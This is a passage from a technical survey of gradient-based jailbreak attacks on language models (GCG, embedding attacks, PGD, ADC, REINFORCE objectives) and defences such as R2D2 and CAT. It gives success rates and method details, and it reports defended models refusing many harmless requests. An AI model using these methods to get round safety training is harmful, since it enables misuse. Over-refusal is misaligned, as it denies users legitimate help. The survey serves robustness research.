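Jain and colleagues had already objected to studying such attackers because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safety training away. Schwinn and colleagues reply that their attack takes less computation. They trained one set of embeddings on 130 requests to Llama 2 and tested it on the remaining 390. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps. The attack matched that rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory and needed no examples of harmful replies. But 50 steps of fine-tuning takes little computation, so the objection still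 has force when the attacker only wants to misuse an open model. The attack is more useful for finding out what a model can be made to produce.

A successful attack shows that some embedding produces harmful output, but not that any text does. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, compared successful embeddings with their starting points and found that they had almost the same length and direction. Rounding such an embedding to the nearest token would probably return the token it started from. So a working embedding can be very close to a prompt that the model refuses, and its closeness to real tokens is not evidence that a working text is nearby.

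Unrestricted embedding attacks are also a poor way to compare defences, because they nearly always succeed. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* therefore lets the attacker change only some of the numbers in each embedding. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, the attacker might control the same 112 of 3,584 numbers at every position. Varying the number the attacker controls gives a test that some models can pass.

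Embedding attacks can also lead indirectly to text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues report that a model under embedding attack can write jailbreaks in ordinary language, and that these jailbreaks, when tested as text, work on safety-trained models.

### Recovering facts a model was supposed to forget

Unlearning methods try to delete particular knowledge from a trained model, and attacks on embeddings can show that they failed. If any input brings the knowledge back, the weights still contain it, even if that input is not text.

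Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 short-answer questions, of which the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned version 3.6%. The attack was optimized to make the model begin its reply with an agreeing phrase that did not contain the answer. With one embedding shared by all the questions, the unlearned model answered 25.5% of them correctly at least once in 100 steps. This rose to 30.9% when they also read outputs from the model's intermediate layers.

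Much of the gain comes from having many tries. Without any attack, sampling 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, with each token drawn from the ten most likely, recovered 27.8%. The original model's 34.5% is for a single answer, so it isn't a fair upper limit. The attack did make correct answers more frequent, at 9.7% of the replies in which it triggered the opening, compared with 3.6% of the random samples. Combining the two methods recovered 38.2%.

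A test on new questions makes it unlikely that the optimizer put the answers into the embedding. An embedding trained on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, with the intermediate layers included, so those answers must have come from the weights.

A second experiment used TOFU, a collection of invented facts. The researchers taught Llama 2 these facts and then applied two unlearning methods to 1% of them. The unlearned models' answers scored 0.28 and 0.26 for word overlap with the correct answer when the models were asked normally, and at least 0.49 under attack.

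### Why training on token attacks was too slow

Training on attacks held up best among the defences for image classifiers. It needs a new attack for every training example because the model changes as it learns. Jain and colleagues note that even strong training schemes for images use fewer than ten gradient steps to build the attack for each training step, whereas a single GCG suffix can take hours to find.

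The researchers tried a substitute that needed less computation, mixing prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot into the instruction-training data. A fifth of the examples paired such a prompt with a refusal. GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time, compared with 96% without the extra data, presumably because the human-written prompts were too unlike GCG's suffixes to teach the model anything about them. When the researchers also trained the model away from the harmful replies, it responded to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm".

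Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found a way to use GCG itself. On a model with 7 billion parameters, one GCG attack took them 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. Their method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and goes on improving them as the model changes:

1. It draws eight attacks from the pool.
2. It gives each one five more GCG steps against the current model.
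3. It updates the model's weights on the eight results and on ordinary chat data.
4. After every 50 updates, it restarts 20% of the pool.

The weight update minimizes

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + the usual loss on chat data

where x is the attacked prompt, t the harmful target and r a fixed refusal. The first term pushes the model away from the target, and the second pulls it towards the refusal. The chat data is there to keep the model useful.

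Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours. Building 4,000 attacks from scratch at 20 minutes each would have taken about 1,330 chip-hours. The attacks are weaker, however, because each one in the pool is selected only about 22 times and so gets roughly 110 GCG steps over the whole run, or fewer if it is restarted.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, which had been among the hardest models to attack. The defence was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in plain language. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar chat model without the defence.

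### Training on embedding noise

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, dropped the tokens. Their method, CAT, adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, with the length of each δᵢ limited to ε. Ten signed gradient steps choose the vectors that make the harmful target t most likely. The model's weights then change to minimize

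−log p(r | E(x) + δ) + log p(t | E(x) + δ) − log p(a | q)

E(x) stands for the request's embeddings, and the last term is the ordinary loss for answers a to harmless questions q. Cut-offs stop the first two terms from dominating. For the larger models, ε was 5% or 7.5% of the average length of a token's embedding, presumably much less than the distance to another token's embedding.

A variant called CAPO needs no harmless data. It compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original, p₀, and computes

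h = log [p(r | E(x) + δ) / p₀(r | x)] − log [p(t | E(x) + δ) / p₀(t | x)]

The quantity h measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the target than the original model did. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², so with β = 0.25 it is lowest at h = 2. Training stops increasing h at that point, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

One attack takes 20 passes in CAT and 2,570 in R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues put R2D2's total at 166 million passes, which would be about 700 times CAT's 234,000 and 300 times CAPO's 553,000. Their count for R2D2 assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight attacks each. At those settings, the attacks would take about 10 million passes, roughly 44 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's.

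The experiment tested whether a model trained only on embedding noise would resist attacks made of real text. The table gives attack success rates on 40 requests from HarmBench, so each request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
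| Phi-3-Mini | none added | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | none added | 70% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | none added | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
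| | CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | none added | 42.5% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |

(The paper's text gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%.)

GCG did much worse against every model trained on noise. The noise was essential, because the same preference training without it changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, up on Phi and down on Gemma. The training was less effective against PAIR, which still succeeded against Mistral 77.5% of the time, and CAT made no difference to PAIR's success rate on Phi.

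Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack, which needs less compute, to estimate the loss under GCG. The p-value they give implies that the correlation was calculated from about four models, all variants of Gemma, so it is weak evidence for replacing GCG in evaluations.

### What the models lost

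All the trained models got worse at conversation, with MT-Bench scores falling by 0.2 points for Llama 2 and up to 1.8 for Zephyr. Refusals of harmless requests are the more visible problem. R2D2's model refused more than half of them, and Phi trained with CAT refused about a third.

Earlier evaluations had missed this because researchers usually measured safety with the chat template (the markers that a chat application puts around a user's message) and general knowledge without it. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat and still score well on knowledge. With the template, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

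The models had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. The training requests were mostly commands, and R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. When harmful requests were phrased politely, with no optimized suffix, R2D2's model complied with 12.5% of them and Mistral trained with CAT complied with 15%. Their undefended counterparts complied more often, Zephyr with 52.5% and Mistral with 42.5%. Still, R2D2's model was less safe than GCG's low success rate against it had suggested.

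Training models against embedding attacks made them more resistant when the noise was limited, but it did not remove the weakness. When Xhonneux and colleagues lifted the limit, the attack drove the loss to zero on all their models, with or without this training. The defence is therefore useful against people who can only enter text prompts, but someone with the weights can get around it.

### Retests and successors

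Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, retrained six models with CAT and proposed a successor, ER-CAT. They measured helpfulness by how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT |
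|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

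The protection against GCG remains, but the loss of helpfulness looks far worse than it did on MT-Bench. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% of comparisons to 16%. PAIR succeeded against this version of Mistral 12.2% of the time, compared with the 77.5% that Xhonneux's group found on an earlier version. Part of the difference may be because a model that gives poor answers to everything is also hard to jailbreak.

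ER-CAT comes out of a theory of why embedding noise should help at all. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from N examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last M of them by up to ρ each. They prove that the model's error after training on noise of size ε is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. More noise in training makes the bound smaller, so noise in the embeddings protects against changes to the inputs.

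The theorem holds for the simplified model, but it assumes an attacker who can alter an input by any small amount. In text, an attacker who swaps tokens has to jump from one embedding to another, usually much farther than the noise reached in training. The bound also treats the singular values as fixed, although training can change them.

The formula suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so ER-CAT penalizes the spread of the singular values. Under ER-CAT, Vicuna kept much more of its helpfulness than under CAT, and Llama 2 became harder to attack, but Llama 3.1 lost even more helpfulness than it had under CAT. It is unclear how much the penalty contributes, because ER-CAT also gives the safety loss a fifth of the weight it has in CAT, and that alone could make a model more helpful. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen.

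Xhonneux and colleagues describe latent adversarial training, developed at the same time as CAT, which perturbs the model's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. Fu and Wang mention a 2025 method that trains on both real jailbreak prompts and embedding noise, which might help against attacks like PAIR.

### Why noise helped more than it did in 2018

In the HotFlip experiments, training on embedding noise lowered the attack's success rate only from 98% to 87%, while training on real character flips lowered it much further. On Gemma 2B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 70% to 5%. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, and none of these studies tests why their results differ, so the explanations that follow are conjecture except where an experiment bears on them.

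The task may have become easier. A news classifier has to tell four topics apart throughout the region the noise covers, while a chatbot can learn to give the same short refusal around every harmful request. This would be consistent with the side effects, since a model that learns to refuse over a wide region will also refuse some harmless requests.

Stronger noise is another possible explanation. The 2018 training used a single small step, as FGSM does, while CAT uses ten. But there is some evidence against this. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma using CAPO with only one step, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, at least as much as with ten. They tested only one model and one attack, so more steps might still matter against an attack stronger than GCG.

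How robust a trained model appears may depend most on the attack used to test it. HotFlip only had to make the classifier choose any wrong topic, and it nearly always succeeded on an undefended model. GCG has to reach one particular text, and its search often fails even without a defense, so making that text somewhat harder to reach could be enough to stop it. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss on their trained model, even with more steps. Unlimited embedding attacks still reached zero loss on the models trained with CAT. There may therefore be working prompts that GCG does not find, a doubt that Carlini and colleagues raised about Vicuna in 2023. Applying their test with known solutions to a model before and after CAT would help to settle this.

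Newer and larger models are probably not the full explanation, because embedding noise hardly helped the modern language model that Cohen and colleagues tested on misspelled words in 2026.

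## Projected gradient descent on relaxed tokens

An attack on embeddings can succeed in a few gradient steps, but it produces vectors that nobody can type as a prompt. In 2024, Geisler and colleagues sought a method that would keep much of this speed and still produce text. Like GBDA, their method optimized blends of tokens, but it used PGD instead of ordinary gradient descent and kept the blends closer to real tokens during the search.

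The token weights at each position must be nonnegative and sum to 1. The set of all such weightings is the probability simplex. For three tokens, it is a triangle whose corners are the one-hot vectors and whose other points are blends of tokens. GBDA's softmax keeps the weights on the simplex. PGD updates the weights directly, so a gradient step can move them off the simplex, and a projection then moves them back.

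### Two projections

The first projection moves to the nearest point on the simplex. It subtracts the same amount ψ from every weight and replaces negative results with zero:

p_v = max(s_v − ψ, 0)

Here s_v is the weight of token v after the gradient step, and ψ is the amount subtracted from each weight to make the results add up to 1. Suppose the step gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.2). If only the first two tokens keep any weight, their total of 1.4 is 0.4 too high, so ψ is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from the third weight gives −0.4, which confirms that its weight becomes 0, and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0). With a full vocabulary, the algorithm sorts the weights to find how many tokens keep a nonzero weight.

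The projections can set token weights to exactly zero, whereas a softmax leaves every token with some weight. On one example prompt for Falcon 7B Instruct, they cut the number of tokens with nonzero weight at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

A position with weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) is still a blend, and rounding it could raise the loss sharply. The second projection therefore limits how widely the weight is spread, which it measures with the Gini index, a form of entropy:

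S = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_V²)

S is 0 for a single token, 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3, 0) and 0.5 for an even blend of two tokens. Weightings of the same tokens with the same S lie at the same distance from the even blend of those tokens. If S is above the limit, the attack moves the weights straight away from the even blend of the tokens with nonzero weight until S falls to the limit. With a limit of 0.32, (0.7, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0). With more tokens, this move can make some weights negative, and the attack then repeats the simplex projection. S may still be above the limit afterward, but later steps keep lowering it.

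(The published pseudocode appears to have its comparison reversed. Read literally, it would pull concentrated weights back towards the even blend, the opposite of what the paper describes.)

In the toy vocabulary with only tokens a and c, whose embeddings are 0 and 3, a blend of two thirds a and one third c has a loss of 0 and an S of 0.44. A limit of 0.32 on S rules out this blend, and the best one still allowed is 0.8 of a and 0.2 of c, with a loss of 0.16. At a limit of 0, only the tokens themselves remain, with losses of 1 and 4. Tightening the limit thus closes the relaxation gap, but it also brings back the isolated points that small steps cannot move between. Geisler and colleagues tighten the limit gradually at first, then alternately loosen and tighten it.

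### Rounding and variable length

After both projections, the attack picks the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text and records the true loss. The next gradient step continues from the blend of tokens, not from the rounded text. PEZ instead computes every gradient at real tokens. PGD returns the best text it has found, so a late step that makes the suffix worse does not affect the result. If the text has not improved for a set number of steps, the search restarts from the best one so far.

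PGD can also change the length of the suffix, which GBDA cannot. It gives each position a number m between 0 and 1 and adds log m to the scores that determine how much attention the model pays to that token. This multiplies the token's attention weight by m before the model normalizes the weights to sum to 1. The token has its full effect at m = 1 and none at m = 0, so gradient descent can insert or remove it gradually by changing m.

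### Sixty seconds on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared three attacks on Vicuna, using the opening of an agreeing reply as the target.

| Attack | Attack success rate within 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

In 60 seconds, PGD takes about 1,700 steps and GCG about 18. A PGD step changes every position but may leave the rounded text unchanged. In this experiment, GCG checks 256 candidates at each step and always changes exactly one token. PGD and GCG have similar success rates, and the claim that PGD is faster rests mainly on how soon each attack makes the target probable. PGD needed as little as a tenth of the computing time to reach that point.

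Each PGD time is the total for a batch of 25 prompts attacked in parallel, divided by 25, so "60 seconds" means that the whole batch ran for 25 minutes. Someone using PGD on a single request would not get this speed, because one request leaves much of the chip idle. GCG can fill the chip with candidates for one request.

Tuning also matters. The researchers tried 128 settings for PGD and 256 for GBDA, all on Vicuna, and describe no such search for GCG. GBDA's 40% success rate is ten times the 4% that Zou and colleagues had reported for it on Vicuna, so the earlier figure probably depended on the settings as well as the method. But 40% may be too high. The test counts a reply as a success if it contains no typical refusal phrases, and GBDA rarely made the target at all probable, so some of its successes may be replies that neither refuse nor comply.

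Removing parts of PGD had surprisingly little effect on its loss:

| Variable length | Entropy projection | Mean loss on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| Yes | No | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

Each addition lowers the loss by less than its standard error. Geisler and colleagues conclude that most of the gain over GBDA comes from the relaxation, in which the attack adjusts weights directly and projects them onto the simplex. The entropy projection, which they introduced, may contribute little.

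PGD's advantage also varies between models. In Geisler and colleagues' 2025 tests on HarmBench requests, again with a fixed target, PGD did about as well as GCG on Vicuna (87% against 86%), better on Llama 3 (57% against 35%) and worse on Llama 2 (17% against 32%). PGD had 25 free tokens before the request and 25 after it, while GCG had only 20.

### ADC: letting progress set the limit

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the limit on blending to how well the attack is doing. Their method, ADC, takes a gradient step and then keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where S is now a number of tokens:

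S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

When the model predicts eleven target tokens wrongly, S, the average number of tokens each position can blend, is about 60,000. That is more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so the blends are unrestricted. With three wrong tokens, each position can blend 20. With one, S is 2.7, so ADC keeps three tokens at 14 of the 20 positions and two at the other six. Once the model predicts the whole target correctly, each position is limited to a single token.

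ADC then sets negative weights to zero and divides the rest by their sum. With S = 2, (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) becomes (0.64, 0.36, 0). This is not the nearest point on the simplex, but Hu and colleagues found that it works well. They tested the adaptive rule against fixed numbers of tokens on requests from AdvBench:

| Tokens kept per position | Attack success rate, Vicuna | Attack success rate, Llama-2 |
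|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

Keeping three tokens throughout never worked on Llama-2, presumably because nothing forced the blends to become text. Keeping only one means rounding after every step, which tends to stall the search. It still succeeded fairly often here, probably because ADC uses very strong momentum. Each step follows a running total of past gradients, so small gradients add up, as they do in PEZ's continuous copy. Without momentum, even the adaptive rule succeeded only 4.0% of the time on Llama-2 and 11.9% on Vicuna.

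Hu and colleagues also argue against producing the weights with a softmax, because the gradient for each table entry is then proportional to that token's current weight. A token whose weight is almost zero gets almost no gradient and can hardly return, even if it would now be useful. ADC and PGD adjust the weights directly, so a token at zero can come back in the next step.

ADC runs 16 searches from different starting points for up to 5,000 steps each. Each step takes three passes through the model, so the total is at most 240,000 passes, or 93% of GCG's budget. A variant called ADC+ runs eight searches and, if none succeeds, runs GCG on the best suffix for 100 steps. It uses at most 67% of GCG's budget.

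| Model | Task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Requests | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| | Exact strings | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | Requests | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | Exact strings | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Requests | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | Exact strings | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

On Llama-2, ADC won by 42 points on requests but lost by 9 on exact strings. Part of its lead on requests may come from having more chances, since every attack in the table stops as soon as a text works. ADC tests 16 rounded suffixes per step for up to 5,000 steps, while GCG tests one suffix per step for up to 500. Matching an exact string requires a lower loss, and Hu and colleagues observe that ADC slows down once its loss is low. Adding a short run of GCG made up for this and more than doubled the success rate on Llama-2's strings. The blends quickly find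 a promising region, but exact checks of single swaps work better for the final improvements.

The results for ADC+ are also relevant to the doubt about R2D2, the defence trained on GCG's own suffixes. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, but ADC+ succeeded 26.5% of the time, so the model did have working suffixes that GCG could not find. *Claudini* lists both ADC and PGD among the earlier methods that use continuous relaxation.

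### Exponentiated gradient descent

An attacker can also avoid leaving the simplex in the first place. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply each weight by a positive factor and then divide by the total:

p_v ← p_v · exp(−ηg_v) / Σᵤ pᵤ · exp(−ηgᵤ)

Here g_v is the gradient for token v and η is the step size. If the factor is 2 for the first of three tokens and 1 for the others, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become (1.0, 0.3, 0.2), and dividing by their sum, 1.5, gives (0.67, 0.20, 0.13). The weights stay positive and add up to 1 without a separate projection.

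PGD's projection uses Euclidean distance, which treats a rise in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.011 as the same size as a rise from 0.5 to 0.51, although the first makes the token eleven times as likely. Multiplicative updates respond to ratios instead. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which concerns how models choose their output, describes Euclidean distance as a poor fit for probabilities.

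Unlike multiplication, though, PGD's projection can set weights to exactly zero, which is useful to an attacker. Multiplication is also slow to raise a very small weight. A weight of one in a million has to double about 19 times to reach 0.5, whereas PGD can raise it in one large step. To push the blend towards one token, Biswas and colleagues add a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position. A second term has the opposite effect because it rewards spread. With both terms, the largest weights rose markedly during the search.

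The basic update provably converges to a critical point of the blended loss if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small. The proof does not cover the version used in the experiments, which adjusts its step sizes with the optimizer Adam. It also does not guarantee anything about the text after rounding.

Tests of the attack used 50 requests from each of four collections, and a reply counted as harmful only if two separate models classified it as harmful.

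| Model | GCG | PGD | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

The new method came first on every model, but on Falcon and MPT it beat GCG by only five or six requests out of 200. The comparison with PGD is of limited value. Geisler's group had not released its code, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version, with a step size of 0.01, while Geisler's group used 0.11 in its 2025 experiments. The re-implementation may also differ in its entropy projection, because the pseudocode is doubtful. All attacks ran for the same number of steps, so PGD could not benefit from its main advantage over GCG, which is that its steps take less compute and it can run more of them.

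In a follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) optimized one suffix for 50 requests at a time. Tested on the same requests used in the search, this method succeeded 12.5% of the time on Llama-2 and 52% on Mistral. Suffixes made on Llama-2 succeeded 47% of the time on Mistral and 21% on GPT-3.5. The researchers give no success rates for requests without a suffix, and Mistral complies with many harmful requests without one. They report limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models.

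### Soft-GCG: cooling the blends

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reuses GBDA's Gumbel-softmax. Its method, Soft-GCG, typically lowers the temperature from 2.0 to 0.1 during the search and then takes the token with the highest entry at each position. On Llama-2, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes per search, compared with 81 for GCG on the same hardware, and had a higher reported success rate.

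That rate comes from a search for refusal phrases, which can be misleading. In a separate experiment in the same study, on Llama-2, GCG scored 76% by this test but 0% according to HarmBench's trained judge. Plain requests with no suffix scored 39% by the phrase test. The study did not run the judge on the replies to Soft-GCG's prompts, so the method's speed is better established than its success rate.

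They then attacked four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of Google models, with the same phrase test.

| Model size | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 100% |
| 1 billion | 57.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.6% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The smallest model became incoherent under attack, which the phrase test counts as success. The lower success rate on larger models might mean that they refuse more robustly, or that the search needs more steps on them. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about eight times Llama-2's, also makes each position's table larger, and the study could not separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of safety training.

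For a fixed number of steps, mixing in GCG did not improve Soft-GCG, but a final run of GCG greatly improved ADC at forcing exact strings. These results are compatible because avoiding a refusal phrase requires much less precision than forcing an exact string.

### Sampled answers in place of a fixed target

All these attacks relax the prompt but keep a fixed target text. An attacker could instead relax the model's own answers in the same way. Wichers, Denison and Beirami did so in 2024, using Gumbel-softmax blends for the reply and passing gradients back through both a judge model and the attacked model. In their 2025 attack, Geisler and colleagues leave the replies as real text and optimize their average score:

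J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · R(y)

The sum runs over all possible replies y to prompt x, and R(y) is a judge model's score from 0 to 1. If the score equals the probability that a reply is harmful, J is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply. A sampled reply does not change smoothly with the prompt, but its probability does. Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p,

∇J(x) = the average, over sampled replies, of R(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

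Reinforcement learning calls this estimate REINFORCE. The attacker needs the gradients of the attacked model but only the scores of the judge.

The estimate is noisy with few samples, so the attack weights each reply by its score minus the average score of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The attack then makes the first reply more probable and the other two less probable. If every reply scored zero, all the weights would be zero and the search would have no direction, so the formula includes a small constant that pushes the prompt away from all of those replies.

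Random samples alone would rarely help at the start, when the model refuses nearly everything, so the attack uses up to four replies: the usual agreeing opening, one random sample, the reply made of the model's most probable tokens, and the most useful harmful reply found so far. This biases the estimate. If the attack uses only the agreeing opening and gives it a score of 1, it reduces to the ordinary fixed-target attack.

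In tests on Llama 3 with GCG, the fixed target alone gave a success rate of 35%. Adding a random sample and extending the opening to full length left it at 34%. Adding the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable reply raised it to 73%. In one run, a random reply became harmful at step 7 and the most probable reply at step 17. After that, the agreeing opening became less probable again. It had helped to start the search, but the model ended up complying in different words.

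The new objective improved PGD as well as GCG:

| Model | PGD, fixed target | PGD, scored replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87% | 94% |

The PGD results help rule out the worry that GCG's gains could have come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The GCG experiments used the same judge to guide the search and to measure success. For lack of memory, the PGD experiments used a smaller judge during the search and the larger one only for the final count. PGD's gains persisted, except on Llama 2, where they were slight. Ben-Tov and Sharif also identify the standard agreeing target as a bottleneck.

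The same study tests GCG's gradient more directly than the earlier comparisons with random search did. On Llama 3, the researchers kept GCG's search and changed only how it proposed swaps. Random proposals did worst, whichever objective they used to choose the winner, so the gradient carried some useful information even with 512 checks per step. But random proposals still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the researchers used scored replies to choose the winner, so improving how candidates were judged helped more than improving how they were proposed.

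Sampling and scoring replies adds a lot of computation. In the researchers' timing tests, the new objective made a GCG step take 9.4 times as long and a PGD step 33.3 times as long. The slowdown is larger for PGD because its ordinary step needs little computation, while GCG already spends most of its time checking candidates. Even so, on the two models in those tests, both attacks with scored replies generally achieved more in a given time than ordinary GCG did.

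## Comparisons at equal compute, and optimizers written by AI agents

By 2026, GCG had more than 30 descendants, and their papers usually reported gains over GCG or over one another. Those gains were hard to compare because the experiments used different models, objectives and budgets. For example, in tests by Xu and colleagues, an improved version called I-GCG succeeded on every request to Llama-2-7B. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of 29.8% for I-GCG on the same model, and 43.7% for plain GCG. Both results may be correct, because Xu's group optimized a separate suffix for each request, whereas Xiao's group optimized one suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200.

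New optimizers also tend to come with a new objective or prompt. Most of TAO-Attack's gain came from its objective, but comparing the whole attack with GCG would make all of it look like an improvement in the search. Xiao's group ends every prompt with an instruction to begin the reply with the target text, which probably makes the target more likely even before the search begins.

Budgets were a further problem because papers often counted steps, and a step can take very different amounts of computation. A common approximation counts arithmetic operations:

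forward pass ≈ 2N(i + o), backward pass ≈ 4N(i + o)

Here N is the number of weights, excluding embeddings, and i + o is the total number of input and output tokens. With 7 billion weights and 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.4 × 10¹² operations. A GCG step with 512 checks and one gradient takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁴, while one gradient step on a single blended prompt takes 4.2 × 10¹². For the same number of steps, GCG therefore uses about 170 times as much computation.

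Running time is no safer as a measure. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their own version of GCG and a popular older one with identical settings. The two reached almost the same average loss, 0.60 and 0.63, but took about 60 and 149 minutes. Xiao's group gives its own search and GCG the same 500 updates, yet reports 195 minutes for one and 471 for the other. They credit the way their search divides its updates among several short runs, but that alone should not make each update faster. (One of their tables also has a caption stating that its standard deviations are placeholders.)

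### Fourteen optimizers with one compute limit

To compare only the search methods, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimizers on the same task in their library, TROPT. Each searched for 20 tokens that, when placed after a harmful request, made the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with a fixed agreeing phrase. All 14 minimized the ordinary token-forcing loss, started from random tokens and could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, about as many as a GCG run with its original settings.

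Each optimizer was run 180 times, once for each combination of four open models (8 to 26 billion parameters), 15 requests and three random seeds. For each combination, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimizers by the lowest loss they reached. They then averaged the ranks and treated a difference of more than 1.48 between averages as statistically significant.

| Optimizer | Source of its proposals | Candidates per step | Average rank |
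|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | running average of gradients | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | random | 32 | about 5 |

PAL was significantly better than GCG, but MAC was not. HotFlip, which never checks the true loss of a swap, was significantly worse than every other method. GBDA and PEZ also did poorly.

The leading methods differ from GCG in batch size as well as in their main ideas. With 128 candidates per step, PAL can take nearly four times as many steps as GCG for the same computation, which could explain some or all of its lead. Ben-Tov and Sharif also added MAC's running average to PAL, and the combination was statistically tied with both, so averaging the gradients may contribute little.

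Comparing PAL with RAL comes close to the controlled test of the gradient that earlier studies lacked. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, though it also checks fewer candidates per step. The gap of about two ranks between them suggests that the gradient helps even when a random search can use the computation it saves to run more steps. But RAL did about as well as GCG, so good settings can make up for having no gradient.

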